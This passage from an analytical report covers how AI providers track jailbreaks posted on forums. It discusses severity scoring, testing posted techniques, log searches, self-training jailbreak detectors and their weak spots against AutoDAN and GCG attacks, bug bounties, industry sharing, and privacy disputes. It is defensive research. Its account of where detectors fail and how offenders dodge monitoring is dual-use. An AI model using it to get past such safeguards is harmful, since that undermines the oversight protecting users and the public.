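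An analyst can't tell from a new post how long it will be before the technique is used, but can assess some of the factors that determine this. Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, and two of its four scores concern how soon a jailbreak could become a real problem: how easily an attacker can obtain it, and how much effort it takes to turn it into an attack. Anything on an open forum gets the highest score for ease of access, so analysts would have to use the effort score to identify urgent posts. The other two scores measure how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools and how many kinds of attack it helps with. If it adds nothing, the scoring stops, which would rule out many false alarms early. The rating can also go up when no quick fix exists. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic says it will start putting preliminary defences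 in place as soon as it has confirmed how serious they are.

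## How monitoring can be arranged around the lags

A provider can't know from a forum post alone whether a technique works, who is already using it or how much time is left, but it can find out much of this by testing the technique and searching its own records. Anthropic's threat investigations begin with suspicious activity on Claude, and the company lists their stages as detecting, investigating, attributing, disrupting, strengthening and sharing. An investigation that begins with a post needs somewhat different steps. No company seems to have published its full procedure for forum posts, so the one below is a proposal assembled from what companies and researchers have described.

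### From a post to a defence

An analyst first saves a copy of the post, because posts and whole forums disappear. The copy needs a timestamp, the place where the post appeared and a note of whether any readers say the technique works.

The analyst then tries the technique on the company's current models. Piet and colleagues describe an automatic test for universal jailbreaks. Their program removes the request from the prompt, substitutes ten harmful requests of different kinds, and counts the kinds of harm in the replies. If it finds at least five kinds, it treats the prompt as a working jailbreak. Posts that fail the test can wait, but the analyst should keep them on file because the company needs a record of its false alarms to calculate its precision later.

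A working jailbreak may matter very little. One example for Anthropic's draft severity scale is a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw. The jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, assuming no other tool could find the flaw. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak would get the lowest rating.

Next, analysts search the logs for the posted text and for reworded versions of it. Engineers add the post and any matches to the detector's training examples, and check that the retrained detector doesn't block too many harmless requests. Analysts have to repeat the search regularly, because a technique that nobody uses at first may have hundreds of users two months later.

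| Step | Dates to record | What the dates measure |
|---|---|---|
| Save the post | When someone posted it, when the company collected it, when an analyst read it | Detection delay |
| Test the technique | Each test, with the version of the model | How long the technique works |
| Search the logs | Earliest match, oldest log the company still holds | Lead time, or a limit on it |
| Update the detector | Start of work, start of the new defence | Response time |
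| Search again | Each search, latest match | When wide use begins, if it does |

Providers can easily forget to record the date of their oldest log. Suppose someone posts a technique on 1 May, and on 10 May the provider searches the last 30 days of logs and finds nothing. The first match appears on 20 May, so the recorded lead is 19 days. But somebody may have used the technique in March, before the logs begin, so the provider should also record that it can't rule out use before 10 April.

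When the company discovers a technique in its own traffic without help from a post, analysts should also search the forum archive for earlier discussion of it. The share of these techniques with an earlier post is an estimate of coverage.

### Searching the logs when the misuse came first

The in-time calculation counts no benefit to a provider when people used a technique before they discussed it. Searching the logs can still be worthwhile, because one late post may lead an analyst to every account that has pasted the same text. Google may have used the seller's adverts in roughly this way to find the accounts behind the Xanthorox chatbot.

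Searching the logs also shows how many accounts are using the technique, and so how urgent the problem is. Three thousand accounts call for a different response than three, and the number of forum replies is a poor guide to how many there are. An analyst who waits for a second forum user to confirm that the technique works may lose days waiting for evidence that is already in the logs.

Matches from the logs make better training examples than the post, since they include the requests people attached and the ways they changed the wording. Failed attempts are useful too, because they show which versions the existing safeguards stop.

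Investigators can search for more than prompts. Anthropic checks outside information, such as open-source code repositories and industry reports, against its internal systems, and also looks for accounts with unusual activity. A published list of an attacker's internet addresses can therefore be useful even if nobody has described the attacker's prompts.

### Detectors that keep learning

Providers would depend heavily on forums if they could recognise each new jailbreak only from a post about it. Piet and colleagues tested whether a detector could continue to recognise new jailbreaks without such posts. Their dataset, JailbreaksOverTime, has about 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 harmless ones, dated from February to December 2023. They trained a small language model to tell the two apart, using human labels for the first month only, and tested it on the following nine months.

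A detector that was trained once and never updated got steadily worse. It missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% by the end. It missed about 4% on average over the whole test, at a setting that wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless prompts.

In another version, the detector labelled each week's prompts itself. Piet and colleagues treated these labels as correct, added them to the training data, and retrained the detector for the next week. At the same false-positive rate, it missed 0.3% of jailbreaks, which was as good as retraining it every week on human labels.

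Retraining on its own labels improved the detector because jailbreaks in this dataset changed slowly. Each week's prompts resembled ones it already recognised, so nearly all of its labels were right. The method was much weaker when the detector started with one week of human labels instead of a month. It could no longer reach a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and at 0.3% it missed 2.7% of jailbreaks with weekly retraining, 4.4% with monthly retraining and 4.5% without retraining.

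Piet and colleagues built a second method for detecting jailbreaks unlike any seen before. It runs the ten-request test on live traffic, but only on prompts whose replies a separate filter has flagged as harmful, because testing every prompt would take too much compute. It caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that produced a harmful reply and 81.5% of all jailbreak attempts, while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless prompts.

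The self-training detector did better than this on familiar jailbreaks and much worse on unfamiliar ones. Piet and colleagues tried both methods on prompts from two automated attacks, AutoDAN and GCG, that were absent from the dataset. Among the prompts that drew a harmful reply, the second method caught 51% of those from AutoDAN and 79% of those from GCG, while the self-training detector caught 10% and 14%.

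A false-positive rate of 1% is high for a large service. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is a jailbreak. At that rate, the second method would flag about 815 jailbreaks and nearly 10,000 harmless prompts out of a million, so only about one flagged prompt in 13 would be a jailbreak. With the self-training detector set to a 0.1% false-positive rate, about half of the flagged prompts would be jailbreaks. Piet and colleagues therefore suggest using the second method to show analysts possible new threats, and they doubt that it is accurate enough to retrain a detector automatically.

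These results depend on a timeline that is mostly simulated. About 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks come from JailbreakChat, where users voted for prompts that worked. Piet and colleagues recovered the votes for 76 jailbreaks from 188 archived copies of the site, then drew ten prompts at random for each day. They weighted about half of the draws towards the jailbreaks with the most votes, to imitate beginners, and the rest towards those gaining votes fastest, to imitate experienced users. Votes are only a rough guide to how often people used a jailbreak. Each of the 76 also appears about 40 times on average, so most of the prompts given to the detector repeated earlier wording.

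Piet and colleagues also dated each jailbreak's first appearance to the day its votes peaked and ignored earlier votes. This simplification matters more for early warning because the dataset leaves out the period between a jailbreak's first post and its peak popularity, when a warning would be most useful.

The self-training tests also assumed that attackers neither knew about the detector nor tried to evade it. Real attackers adapt, and public jailbreaks for the big commercial models now last days rather than months, so jailbreaks may no longer change slowly enough for self-training to work as it did in 2023.

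Even so, detection on the service can probably replace part of what outside warnings offer. If a provider's detector already catches a newly posted jailbreak, the post adds little. The provider could run every new post through its detector and send analysts only the ones it misses, so they wouldn't have to read hundreds of variations on old prompts.

The replacement is only partial. The second method can't detect a jailbreak until it has worked at least once, so it never warns of first use. It also relies on a filter for harmful replies, which could easily miss a polite, well-written scam message. Neither method helps with open-weight models.

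### Choosing what to read

Nobody has measured the lead and noise of different kinds of source on the same set of techniques, so the following table is a judgement based on the cases and studies described so far.

| Source | Likely lead | Noise | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open communities | Often negative to first use, sometimes days or weeks to wide use | High, but analysts can test most prompts quickly | Spotting techniques that are spreading |
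| Closed chat servers | Longer than in open communities, if an analyst can get in | Unknown | Techniques that members are trying to protect |
| Crime markets | Usually negative to the seller's own misuse | Very high, with many scams and much talk about news stories | Finding services built on a provider's models |
| Research papers | Days to months, though some methods are already in use | Moderate, since many methods are too laborious for most offenders | Testing new kinds of attack |
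| Bug bounties | Possibly the longest, since a report can precede any criminal use | Low, because testers have to show results | Fixing serious weaknesses privately |
| Other AI companies | Positive if offenders haven't yet changed services | Low | Returning offenders and confirmed techniques |

Research papers are worth monitoring even if few people read them. Piet and colleagues left automated attacks out of their main dataset because these are expensive, need expertise and are less common. That could change as soon as somebody packages one as a simple tool, and a provider that had read the paper describing the attack could have a defence ready by then.

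Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting weaknesses, look like the best source for the most dangerous techniques, but researchers often have trouble using them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a specific route for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent xAI's safety address a universal jailbreak, with evidence that it had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply.

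Google holds that fixing such problems takes long-term work across several disciplines, so a disclosure programme is the wrong tool. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. They have a professional interest, since Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers. But it is hard to dispute their practical point that a researcher with no private way to report a jailbreak may publish it on X, so that the provider learns of it at the same time as everyone else.

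Even the existing bounties can delay warnings. Participants in the bounty programmes covering biological and similar weapons sign agreements that forbid them to discuss their findings without permission, even after the weakness is fixed. It is unclear whether they may tell another company whose model has the same weakness. Anthropic's newer programme for cyberattack jailbreaks of Fable 5 pays nothing, but it requires no such agreement and lets researchers alert other affected companies.

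### Sharing between companies

The main channel between AI companies is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes a voluntary agreement that members signed in March 2025. The six participants are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They may share information about weaknesses such as jailbreaks, threats such as suspected attackers, and model capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Recipients may use it only for safety and security, such as improving detectors or testing their own models.

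The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 says that members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and that the Forum planned to try sharing with other frontier companies. The update gives no counts or dates, so outsiders can't tell how long a jailbreak known to one company takes to reach the others. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want figures on how much members use the channel and an independent clearing house that publishes how long each fix takes. The clearing house's figures would be the first regular public data on response times.

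The agreement is deliberately narrow. A fraud workflow that needs no jailbreak doesn't fit it well, and Grok's maker isn't among the six companies. Tips about ordinary abuse, like the one from OpenAI about political posts in Kenya, may therefore depend on other contacts between companies.

A narrow mandate for sharing has advantages, though. The Frontier Model Forum warns that under a vague one, members can receive too many reports without context, while the people who need a particular report never see it. It also fears that companies will share less if doing so triggers a legal duty to report an incident. It recommends voluntary sharing of early-warning signs that fall short of an incident, which would include most forum posts.

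Companies also need a common way to describe what they share. Ferreira reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (November 2026) that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed a system for rating the severity of jailbreaks, modelled on the one for software flaws. It would help a company with fifty incoming reports decide which to read first. But a severity score doesn't by itself show whether two reports concern the same jailbreak, so companies would still need a way to match them.

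Public bodies have made less progress. In January 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a playbook for voluntarily sharing information about threats to AI systems (CISA, 2025). The White House later called for a dedicated sharing centre, but Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) reported in February that talks were continuing and that a CISA official knew of no completion date. A separate group brings together AI developers and essential services to share information about software flaws that AI systems have found (Insurance Journal, *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says*, 2026). The group should help hospitals and banks, but it isn't a channel for reporting how people abuse chatbots.

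In July 2026 researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI weaknesses to a centre that has coordinated fixes for software flaws since 1988. Barton-Cooper and Gleave consider it a first step towards the clearing house they propose, though its success depends on whether AI companies choose to respond.

### How the people being watched respond

Offenders who know that companies read their posts can move to more private channels, as the Discord members who guarded the "Anarchy" jailbreak tried to do in 2023. The most careful people presumably leave first. Those who still post openly will increasingly be beginners who copy older techniques, so the warning time a monitor measures may shrink even if the monitoring is just as good.

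A quick response can also expose the monitor. If a provider blocks a technique a few hours after someone shares it in a closed group of twelve, the members will suspect that one of them is an analyst. The provider may stop one jailbreak but lose every later warning from that group. This problem is smaller when the technique also appears in the provider's own logs, because the provider could plausibly have found it there.

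There seems to be no documented case of offenders planting false leads to mislead an AI company, but forums are full of false leads posted for other reasons, such as adverts for chatbots that don't exist. Analysts can rule out fake jailbreaks with little effort by testing them. They can't test a claim that a group will launch a scam next month, so they can only try to confirm it through other sources.

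False information could do more damage if it reached a detector's training data. Piet and colleagues found that their self-training detector wasn't corrupted by its own mistakes, but nobody in their simulation was trying to mislead it. A company that uses this method should have people check a random sample of the labels, and should keep the previous version of the detector in case it needs to be restored.

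### Privacy and lawful speech

Many people who discuss jailbreaks are curious users or researchers who have harmed nobody. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that even a researcher who intends to report a weakness breaks the providers' rules by looking for it. A company that banned every account matching a forum post would therefore ban some of the people most likely to report weaknesses to it.

Searching logs is more intrusive than reading a public forum because it covers the private conversations of people who posted nothing. Analysts can reduce the intrusion by searching for a technique rather than a person, reading only the matches, and keeping dates and counts without names where possible. For general research on how people use Claude, Anthropic groups conversations into broad topics so that its staff can study patterns without reading each one.

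A company can lose trust by monitoring people secretly, even for a defensible purpose. *Anthropic’s Anti-Surveillance Stance Rings Hollow with Secret Claude Tracker Discovery* (eDiscovery Today, July 2026) relayed an Ars Technica report that Anthropic had hidden a tracker in Claude Code, its programming tool, to monitor users in China. Anthropic quickly removed the tracker after a researcher exposed it and called it a "serious breach of user trust".

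A larger dispute began on 9 September 2026, when Boguslaw (2026), in *Anthropic Is Building a Predictive Surveillance System to Monitor Activists*, accused Anthropic of taking a "pre-crime" approach to its critics. The evidence included an August job advert that listed activism alongside terrorism and crime among the threats an analyst would investigate, and a 2025 podcast in which Anthropic's security staff described a protest near a visiting executive. Samdesk, a company that sends alerts about emerging risks, gave the staff about an hour's notice that the organisers had moved the protest forward, and they took the executive in by a service entrance.

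Boguslaw also cites press reports that Anthropic tracks "persons of interest" and reports threats to the police. In one case, a man told Claude that he had bought a rifle and had Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "in his sights". He later said he had been joking. Anthropic reported him but wouldn't show the police his messages, citing its policy.

The evidence supports a narrower claim than the headline. Despite its own similar headline, Tech Times UK's *Anthropic To Track Anti-AI Activists Before Crime Using 'Predictive' Surveillance* (2026) notes that nothing in the podcast shows Anthropic investigating individual protesters or reporting them to the police. There is also no evidence that Anthropic used Claude to monitor the protest. Still, listing "activism" as a threat without mentioning violence gives peaceful critics reasonable cause for concern.

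Anthropic did not answer Boguslaw's request for comment. According to the summary line of a Turkish article, *Yapay Zekâ Devinden Tartışma Yaratan Hamle* (Ulaş, 2026), the company rejects the allegations, but the line includes neither Anthropic's words nor its reasons, so it is weak evidence of what the company replied.

The team in these reports protects Anthropic's staff and buildings, and the reports don't connect it with the search for jailbreaks. But both kinds of work involve reading public posts to predict what people will do, and outsiders can't check how well a company separates the two. A false alarm about a person can also do much more harm than one about a jailbreak, because it can send police to someone's home rather than just waste an hour of an analyst's time.

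Some defenders of civil liberties want AI companies to watch for abuse more closely. *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* (2026), by three researchers at Citizen Lab, a Canadian group that investigates digital surveillance, examines Anthropic's cases of states using Claude against dissidents abroad. The researchers urge AI companies to detect and refuse such requests, notify people and preserve evidence. Preserving evidence could mean keeping some conversations for longer than 30 days. That would also help date the first use of a technique, but companies would hold more private material that someone could steal or misuse.
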